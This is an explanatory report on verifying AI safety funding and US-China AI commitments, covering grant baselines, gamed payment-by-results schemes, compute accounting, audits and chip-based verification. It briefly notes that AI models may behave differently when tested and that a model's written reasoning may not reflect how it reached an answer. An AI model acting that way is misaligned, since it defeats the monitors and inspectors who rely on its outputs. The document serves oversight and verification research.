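Auditors can match payments to payrolls and invoices. A funder with no staff nearby can hire a local agent to do this, as the Global Fund does in the countries it supports. Site visits are less useful for AI than for health. A visitor to a clinic can count the patients and check the medicine stock, but researchers at their desks look much the same whether they are making a model safer or more powerful. The visitor should therefore be a specialist who can ask the team to run an experiment during the visit.

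Reduced risk is the hardest result to check. Suppose a programme cuts the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1%. A year without a disaster is then 99% likely with the programme and 98% likely without it, so such a year is almost no evidence that the programme worked. Evaluators have to rely instead on earlier signs, such as how many developers adopted a safeguard and how often paid attackers still get past it.

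### What counts as a payment?

In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, without agreeing on exactly what would count. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, reported in *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013–2022* (2024) that the total reached $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year above the target. The charity Oxfam estimated the true value of that year's finance at $28 billion to $35 billion.

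Much of the gap comes from loans, which the OECD counts at their full amount. If a country lends $100 million for ten years at 3% interest, when the borrower would otherwise pay 5%, the cheaper rate is worth about $15 million to the borrower. The OECD counts this loan as $100 million, and Oxfam counts it as about $15 million. Both figures are correct, but the OECD's measures how much money moved, while Oxfam's is closer to what rich countries gave up.

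People also dispute which projects qualify. Reuters found in 2023 that governments had counted a coal plant in Bangladesh, a hotel expansion in Haiti and a chain of chocolate shops in Asia as climate finance. Others ask whether the money is new or comes out of existing aid budgets. In 2015 India's finance ministry accepted only $2.2 billion of the $62 billion that the OECD had reported for the previous year.

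AI safety funders are likely to face the same arguments about totals like Britain's for "AI security" and the value of compute credits. They could avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on definitions before anyone makes a pledge, because afterwards each donor will want to defend the total it has announced.

### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $8 million of its own money on safety next year. A funder gives it $10 million, and the laboratory spends $12 million on safety in total. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the whole grant went to safety work and the laboratory added $2 million. But the laboratory moved the other $6 million it had planned to spend on safety to something else. The grant therefore added only $4 million of safety work, and the funder paid $2.50 for each extra dollar. If the $6 million went into training more powerful models,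 the grant may have increased the risks from AI.

How much safety work a grant bought depends on what the laboratory would have spent without it (the baseline). In the table, the grant is always $10 million and the final spending is always $12 million.

| Spending without the grant | Added by the grant | Paid for each $1 added |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $7 million | $1.43 |
| $8 million | $4 million | $2.50 |
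| $10 million | $2 million | $5.00 |
| $12 million | Nothing | No extra work at any price |

Once a laboratory has taken the money, nobody can observe what it would have spent without it, so the funder has to estimate that baseline. The simplest way is to project from past spending. If the laboratory spent $6 million two years ago and $7 million last year, $8 million is a sensible guess for this year. A budget that the laboratory's board approved before the fund was announced is better evidence, because a laboratory that expects a grant can cut its planned spending beforehand to look more deserving.

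Funders can also compare grant winners with rejected applicants. The Alignment Project could compare the shortlisted teams that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. If a fund draws lots among proposals with similar scores, the comparison is even better because the two groups differ only by chance. Suppose 40 teams tie and 20 of them win £450,000 each. Two years later, the winners have spent an average of £700,000 on safety work and the losers £400,000. The grants added about £300,000 of safety spending per team, so the funder paid about £1.50 for each extra pound spent on safety.

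With so few teams, one unusually rich laboratory could change the averages a lot. The teams that lost also have little reason to fill in a survey, so the fund should pay them a small fee. Some of them will have found another donor, who then had less to give to somebody else. Comparing winners with losers leaves out this effect on other projects, so it can make a grant look less useful to the field than it was.

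### Paying for results

A funder can also pay only when a team delivers a result, so that it does not have to check every invoice. But the team will then concentrate on whatever the funder measures. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and a bonus for one task gives the worker a reason to spend less effort on the others. If an important task cannot be measured, the best contract may have no bonus, even for tasks that are easy to measure.

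Suppose a team has 100 days to look for faults in a model. It spends x days on common faults, which the funder can count, and y days on rare but dangerous ones, which the funder can't. The work is worth √(x × y) to the funder, so neither kind is much use without the other. On a fixed salary, the team divides its time equally, and the work is worth 50. With a bonus for each fault found, the team spends 90 days on common faults and 10 on rare ones. The funder counts more faults, but the work is worth only 30. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the two kinds of task to different people, so a fund might pay one team for each common fault it finds and another a salary to look for rare ones.

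Payment by results can also tempt people to misreport. Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries pay for vaccination, paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports with household surveys in 51 countries. Governments had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but would have owed about $150 million based on the surveys.

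Some of the difference may be honest error. *Global Routine Vaccination Coverage* explains that administrative figures can be wrong about either the number of doses or the number of children. If a district vaccinates 900 children and believes 1,000 live there, it will report 90% coverage. If 1,200 live there, the true figure is 75%. But random mistakes should partly cancel out across 51 countries, and the official total was almost twice the survey estimate. Gavi had sent auditors to compare clinics' registers with national totals, but that check won't find a dose that a nurse recorded and never gave.

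The programme still did a lot of good. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* checked its results against household surveys, because critics had accused governments of inflating their figures. It estimated that Gavi raised coverage with this vaccine by 8.23 percentage points in eligible countries, with a margin of error from 2.46 to 14.01 points. So some of the results a funder pays for can be exaggerated while others are real. An independent survey would have shown Gavi which results were real, and a survey costs little compared with $140 million of excess payments.

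### The factories that made more waste

The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries meet their climate targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. Some of the cheapest credits came from burning HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, estimated in *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) that refrigerant plants could make five times as much profit from carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, as from selling the refrigerant. Each tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The rules at the time let a plant claim for up to 30 kilograms of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant, which earned it 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each.

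Using the projects' own data, Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) described two plants whose waste rate rose once they could earn credits, and several whose yearly refrigerant output exactly matched the amount eligible for credits. Calel (2011), an economist at the London School of Economics, found Schneider's evidence compelling and agreed that the programme's safeguards had failed.

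Those safeguards were meant to establish a realistic baseline, but the factories could influence how much waste gas they produced. An auditor who visited one would have seen accurate meters and a working incinerator that really did destroy the gas, even though some of that gas should never have been produced.

EIA's *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated* counts about 260 million credits from these projects since 2005, mostly in China and India, for which buyers paid several billion euros. At 11,700 credits per tonne, those credits represent only about 22,000 tonnes of gas. The projects may still have helped the climate overall, because most of the gas might otherwise have escaped. Leard and Bento point out that the net effect depends on how much the programme paid for reductions that weren't real and how much it underpaid for real ones under rules that were deliberately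 cautious.

The programme's board later cut the ratio that plants could claim from 3% to 1%, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013. Plants have little reason to make extra waste if they can claim credits only up to the ratio that any well-run plant can achieve. AI safety funders could easily repeat the original mistake by paying developers for each dangerous fault they fix, because a developer could then release early versions with more faults.

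### OpenAI's promise of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It did not state how much compute that was, set a yearly schedule or list the work that would count, and it named nobody to check that OpenAI kept the commitment.

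OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised 20%. Company leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

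Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. In OpenAI's defence, more than three of the four years remained, and the company had said in its original announcement that it expected other teams to contribute to the work. In August 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the promise as covering safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep because it could include work on ordinary products.

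Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 on safety work, because they knew neither the total nor the share that went to safety. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, safety work might have received only a small share of its overall compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years. The promised 20 units would be about 1.3% of the 1,500 units it used.

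Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that divides its compute among safety research, capability research (which makes models more powerful) and customers. Among the simple rules he tested, committing to a constant share for safety before knowing how well the research would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capability. In his model, taking extra safety compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. These results depend on assumed values, but when a laboratory claims to have increased its safety compute, funders should still ask where the extra compute came from.

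Developers have begun to publish somewhat better figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) ("Anthropic proposes three measurements to understand the pace of development"), Anthropic spent 6% of its AI research and development compute on safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Of the compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety. Anthropic added that safety research tends to need less compute than training large models, which is true but also makes a low share look better. Anthropic also chose which week to report and how to define safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures, which would make them much more useful.

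Whether funders' money bought safety work can depend on how "safety work" is defined. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a system for watching OpenAI's own models. That monitoring is safety work, but it is not research. A company that counted it could claim to use a good part of its compute on safety without studying any open problems.

### Capability work with a safety label

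Some mislabelling is deliberate, but much of it comes from the overlap between safety and capability research. A team can truthfully describe the same project as alignment research in a grant application and as product development to its managers.

Safety tests do not always separate safety from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their capability ranking, with 100% meaning a perfect match. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests averaged 67.5%, so MT-Bench was no more distinct from capability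 than a typical capability test.

A developer could therefore raise its score on such a test by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues looked at models that are now old, and newer safety tests may do better. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be worth having, since a model that understands medicine is less likely to poison a patient by mistake. A test can also have a low correlation with capability because it is badly designed. The finding is still a good reason not to pay for raw scores.

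A funder can pay for improvement beyond what capability alone would predict. Suppose a developer's old model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one, trained with a new safety method, scores 74. The baseline is the average score of other models about as capable as the new one but trained without the method. If that average is 70, the funder would credit the method with about 4 of the 14 points gained.

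Funders also need a rule for borderline projects. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes one for limiting how much compute companies spend on making AI more powerful. It errs towards classifying harmless work as capability research, so that capability research doesn't pass as something else, and it ignores work that uses hardly any compute. This suits a limit on companies, which have a strong incentive to relabel their projects, but it is too strict for a grant programme because much valuable safety research also makes models more capable. A funder could support such projects while listing them separately, and ask applicants who else would pay for the work. The grant probably adds nothing if the company's own product division would.

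### Which checks are worth having?

Milestones let a funder pay in stages and stop if a project isn't making progress. They work well for building a dataset or a testing tool. A research milestone such as "publish two papers" is easy to confirm, but a team can easily meet it with two poor papers. A better milestone requires the team to release code that another group can run. An honest account of why an idea failed should also count as meeting a milestone, or teams will propose only what they already know will succeed.

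Registered plans address a different problem, selective reporting. A team records its question, methods and measure of success before it sees any results. Without such a plan, it could try 20 useless ways of detecting deceptive models and report only the one that seemed to work. If each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers whose plans a journal had reviewed in advance. The two groups of papers may have covered different kinds of question, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

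Compute logs can show what a team ran. If a university rents its computers, the cloud company can confirm the hours, which gives the funder a record that the grantee did not write. But a developer using its own data centre controls the log. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every job with its owner, hardware, code and data, then publish a breakdown of their compute use that an outside auditor verifies. The published breakdown would describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

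If 10% of the compute in that category is really capability work, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some of it. If 2% is, the chance falls to 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example of a company's accounts, research outside capability work takes 4% of compute. If the error is 6 percentage points, it could be larger than the category a safety funder cares about.

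Logs also don't measure quality, and a clever idea may need hardly any compute. Replication is the better check on results. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. AI experiments are often easier to repeat because the team can share its code, but not if the work depends on a model that the developer has since changed or withdrawn. A fund the size of the Alignment Project could set aside 5% of its £27 million for replications. At £50,000 each, that would pay for 27, almost one for every two projects.

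Researchers object that heavy checks discourage exploration, and there is some evidence for this. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants. The institute gives long grants and tolerates early failure, while the government grants were shorter and had stricter reviews. The institute's scientists produced far more highly cited papers, but also more flops. The institute also chose its own scientists and supported them generously, so the checks were not the only difference. Still, AI safety needs new ideas badly enough that a few extra flops would be worth accepting.

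The objection applies much more to detailed plans and frequent reviews than to checks after the work is done. A funder can let a team change direction freely and still ask for its code, its accounts and a plain statement of what it tried. Auditing a random sample of grants keeps the burden low. If a team could gain £50,000 by misusing a grant and the funder audits one grant in five, a penalty of more than £250,000 should deter it, provided an audit would find the misuse. Losing the chance of another £450,000 grant may be enough for a team that expects to win one.

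Small exploratory grants to universities need little more than this. A payment of many millions to an AI developer needs much closer scrutiny, because the developer has other uses for the money, controls most of the evidence and can handle the paperwork more easily. The funder should agree on the baseline, the definition of safety work and the auditor's access before it pays, since it has little bargaining power afterwards.

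## How can states check each other's AI safety commitments?

States have to check each other's commitments without the leverage that a funder has over its grantees. Inspectors have decades of experience with nuclear material and chemical plants, but most of the tools for checking AI commitments are still prototypes.

### From a promise to a checkable claim

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). No inspector could check compliance with this statement, because it doesn't specify a system, an action or a limit.

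States could make a narrower promise that no developer will deploy a model above a certain level without an outside test. They would still have to define several terms, including that level. Ideally it would be based on what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training, so governments have tended to use training compute instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10²⁶ operations as the threshold that had emerged by then and expected it to rise. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a compute threshold misses a dangerous model if its developer has found a way to train it with less compute.

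The states also have to decide whether "deploy" includes use inside the company, who counts as an outside tester, and what the tester may see. Under the promise's current wording, a developer could release a model that had failed its test.

Once the states have settled all this, they can split the promise into three claims:

1. The developer has declared every model it has trained above the threshold.
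2. An approved tester examined each one before its release.
3. The model that customers use is the same one that the tester examined.

A signed report can support a claim that a model was tested. To support a claim that the model is still the same, the tester can record a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. A claim that a list of models is complete is much harder to check, because no document can show that another model doesn't exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) similarly distinguishes verifying compliance from verifying comprehensiveness.

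The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks similar commitments by states not to divert nuclear material to weapons. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect within about a month if that much unirradiated plutonium goes missing. AI has no comparable unit, so negotiators would have to rely on rougher measures.

Some rules would remain hard to check even with good definitions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the United States and China might agree to keep their models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) readable to monitors. An inspector could confirm that a developer stores this text, but would find it much harder to confirm that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

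### Three ways to check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November 2026. Its 12 authors, who include Chinese and Western researchers, say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Other researchers' proposals suggest how each approach could work for the testing rule.

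Oversight relies on people examining records, questioning staff and testing systems. The developer would give a regulator its list of models and test reports. An auditor would compare the list with the company's computing records, interview employees and repeat some of the tests. Staff who knew of a hidden model could also report it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and warns that companies' reports about themselves can't replace outside oversight.

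Auditing is the approach closest to ready, because auditors already do similar work in other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that sets out what auditors can and cannot conclude from each kind of audit. It recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It also recommends that auditors examine how companies use models internally, and calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors.

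Governments would find it harder to oversee a rival's AI developers than their own. If American inspectors visited a Chinese developer, they would need access to its staff, records and models, and China would suspect them of spying. Each government could instead inspect its own companies and share the results, but then each would have to trust the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Inspectors would also need special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without them, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations.

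Proof-based verification aims to supply those tools. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show another party that the result is valid, without revealing the data. For the testing rule, the steps might be:

1. The developer gives the other side a hash of its model.
2. Both sides agree on the test program.
3. The developer runs the test on a chip that seals off the computation and signs a record of which program it ran on which file.
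4. The other side checks the signature and reads the result, but never sees the model.
5. After release, the developer provides similar proof that randomly chosen answers to customers came from the same model.

Some recent Nvidia chips can already do this on a limited scale for work that isn't very sensitive, according to the Oxford Martin researchers. They think extremely sensitive work would require serious investment in data centre security. Purely mathematical proofs don't depend on a trusted chip, but they are still far too slow for routine use on the largest models. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong at Tsinghua University, argues for this approach, so it has support in China as well. Its main gap is that even a perfect proof about one model reveals nothing about a second model in another building, and it also can't make a poor test informative.

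Infrastructure-based verification looks for undeclared training runs. It relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. States would first register large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were at their registered locations, then check that each site's activity matched its owner's declaration. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing.

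In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They think the United States could introduce all of these checks in about a year. They designed the checks for export controls, but argue that the same methods could also help monitor an international agreement. Confirming what a chip is used for inside a rival's data centre will probably take longer.

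*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the smallest detectable site would have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, but warns that this figure rests on one analysis and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Given enough time, a state could therefore train a model covered by the rule at a site near the limit of detection. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than researchers using public data can, though they may not want to reveal how.

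| Approach | What it checks | Access needed | Maturity | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Records, tests and company conduct | Staff, documents and models | Usable now, but short of auditors | Well-hidden models, and models that behave differently in tests |
| Proof-based | Specific claims about a declared model | Little secret data, but a trusted chip or method | Limited use now | Models that nobody declared |
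| Infrastructure-based | Chips, data centres and their workloads | Sites, chip records and possibly network cables | Location checks fairly soon, workload checks later | Small sites, and research that needs little compute |

The approaches cover some of each other's gaps. Infrastructure checks can make it harder to hide a model, proofs can show that a declared model passed its test, and auditors can judge whether the test was sound. A stricter agreement would depend on all three. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. A researcher with a good idea and a few chips could break the restriction on research without being noticed.

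### When inspection deters cheating

Inspectors don't have to visit every site. A state that cares only about its own gains will keep a rule if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that inspectors detect a violation, F is the state's loss from the penalty, and G is its gain from cheating.

Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, five of them break the rule, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 32%, so they find at least one about 68% of the time. If cheating is worth $2 billion to the state, the penalty has to cost it more than about $2.9 billion to deter cheating.

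The calculation depends on the violators being on the list. The table keeps the 100 declared sites and 20 visits but moves some of the five violators to undeclared sites.

| Violators on the list | Undeclared violators | Chance of finding at least one | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 68% | $2.9 billion |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | $3.4 billion |
| 3 | 2 | 49% | $4.1 billion |
| 2 | 3 | 36% | $5.5 billion |
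| 1 | 4 | 20% | $10 billion |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | No penalty is enough |

If all five sites were on the list, 45 visits would raise the chance of detection to 95%. If none were, even 100 visits would find nothing, and the inspectors would need satellite images, electricity records, chip sales data or an informant. If these gave them a 5% chance each year of finding each hidden site, they would have a 23% chance each year of finding at least one of the five. A state with only one hidden site would face a 5% chance of detection, and the penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to deter it.

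Inspectors can also visit the right building and miss the violation. If they recognise only half of the violations they come across, the 68% in the first row falls to 41%. More sensitive tests would help but might raise false alarms. A test that wrongly flags an honest site 2% of the time would produce at least one false alarm in a third of years with 20 visits. The two governments would need a way to settle such cases without exposing an innocent company's secrets.

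If the violators continue for three years and inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance of catching at least one rises to 97%, but by then a state may have trained and used several models. If the state expects a lasting military advantage, G may also be larger than any penalty that others could impose on a great power. Often the only realistic penalty is that the other side stops complying too, which deters cheating only if the other side can still catch up.

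### How the nuclear inspectors are paid and trusted

The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s on safeguards, its system for checking nuclear material. That paid for about 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year across more than 180 states, and is only about twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Most of the money comes from assessed contributions based on the UN scale, and the United States pays about a quarter. Members have often given the agency more to inspect while holding its budget almost flat after inflation.

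Some members also pay separately for research. Their national laboratories develop cameras, seals and measuring instruments, and the agency tests these before its inspectors use them. An AI inspectorate could use the same arrangement, since it would be too small at first to develop all its own equipment.

Inspectors can miss a secret weapons programme if they visit only the facilities a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same sites. In 1997 the agency's members approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but it binds only states that accept it. A state can also turn away individual inspectors or stop cooperating, as Iran did in July 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites.

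The IAEA is an awkward model for AI because it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to open to it. In AI, the states that most need checking are the United States and China. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor each country's own regulation, backed by a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, that would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. That is a strong incentive for most countries, but a weak one for the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, and for China, which is trying to make its own.

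The nuclear test ban is a closer match in that respect, because it would apply equally to everyone. States opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996 and soon began building its network, which monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. About 90% of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. The organisation that runs the network costs about $130 million a year, which members pay on a scale adapted from the UN's.

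The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has still not entered into force. The network sends its data to every member so that each can do its own analysis, and the treaty's organisation leaves members to judge whether an event was a violation. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

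Inspection bodies can also offer members benefits in return for accepting inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, support the peaceful use of nuclear energy and chemistry, and suggests that an AI agreement could likewise share safe applications. This would appeal more to countries with little AI industry than to the two leaders.

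### Tools that neither side has to take on trust

Both the inspector and the host have to trust an inspection tool. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show compliance, and the host fears that it will send the host's secrets to the inspecting state. If either side builds the tool alone, the other has good reason to refuse it.

Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. Their instrument took detailed measurements behind an "information barrier" and showed only a red or green light. The specialists made good technical progress, but the governments never used the system.

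Random selection can help address suspicions that the host has tampered with a device. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will probably find out. If it has rigged only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses that one and a 90% chance that the inspector dismantles it. The design must contain no secrets, so that both sides can know exactly what should be inside each device.

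The same approach is harder with AI chips, because nobody can inspect the billions of microscopic parts on each one. China has little reason to trust an American chip's reports on its own work. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster to avoid this problem. The *System overview* also proposes devices on network cables, with separate safeguards to stop them from leaking information. Network equipment is simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could inspect it more thoroughly, but it would still be inside some of the most sensitive buildings in either country.

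Developing verification tools jointly or in public would let each side look for weaknesses before relying on them. Bucknall and colleagues count verification among the subjects best suited to joint work by rivals. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of verification could serve as a guide for evaders. That is a fair reason to keep particular inspection schedules and intelligence sources secret, but a verification method is of little use against a rival if it fails once the rival has read about it.

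Politics also limits what scientists can do together. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. A joint test on American hardware might now need special permission. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over hardware, talent and military uses makes any AI safety talks vulnerable to worries about access and security. Trials on older chips and publicly available models would avoid some of these worries, because they would expose little technology worth stealing.

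### Paying for research before there is a treaty

The Venice signatories wanted international funds to develop verification methods years before states might need them. The history of the nuclear test ban somewhat supports this approach. In 1963, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban and settled for one that excluded underground tests, which, as War on the Rocks points out, were the tests that required intrusive checks. From 1976, an international group of scientists in Geneva worked out how countries could share earthquake data to detect underground explosions, and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When diplomats negotiated the complete ban in the 1990s, much of the technical design was ready.

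The stakes can also justify the money when a treaty looks unlikely. Suppose a programme costs $50 million a year for five years and raises the chance of a useful agreement by one percentage point. The programme is worth its $250 million cost if the agreement would be worth at least $25 billion. At $10 million per life, an agreement that saves 2,500 lives would meet that threshold. Some of the results would be useful even without a treaty, for example in auditing a country's own developers or tracing smuggled chips.

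Sceptics can point to the same history. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, and many opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. The monitoring network has improved greatly since then, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has ever done so. *How to Catch a GPU* concedes that law, commerce and sovereignty may limit verification before technology does. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

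Lack of political will is probably a bigger obstacle than verification at present, as the sceptics argue, but doubts about verification partly explain that lack of will. When someone asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A reliable way to check would remove one of the better reasons for refusing an agreement, though it wouldn't make a government want one.

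This is a reason to fund research and small trials now, and to delay an expensive global network until governments show that they intend to use it. The research should start with methods that are useful within a single country, such as proving that a developer tested the model it released. Funders should also be wary of results that look too reassuring. If states accept a weak check because it is the only one available, they may take more risks than they would without an agreement.

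### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

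Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected it to involve exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November and that most communication still went directly between senior officials.

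The 19 November meeting produced little that anyone could check. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that having at least minimal safeguards was positive. When a reporter asked what the safeguards would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* ("US President Donald Trump spoke with his Chinese counterpart Xi Jinping").

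The next day, Bessent described the most specific result, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Even a written agreement would be very hard to verify, because the two sides would have to agree on what makes an operation "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds counts as involved. Each would also have to let the other examine some of its most secret software.

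The dialogue has no verification or enforcement mechanism, as War on the Rocks pointed out after the September summit, and neither government has announced joint research funding. War on the Rocks finds it more useful to judge the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. That could be valuable in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, the US government could at least tell the Chinese government quickly that it was unintended. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe this, but records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, which Dong recommends, would make the explanation more convincing.

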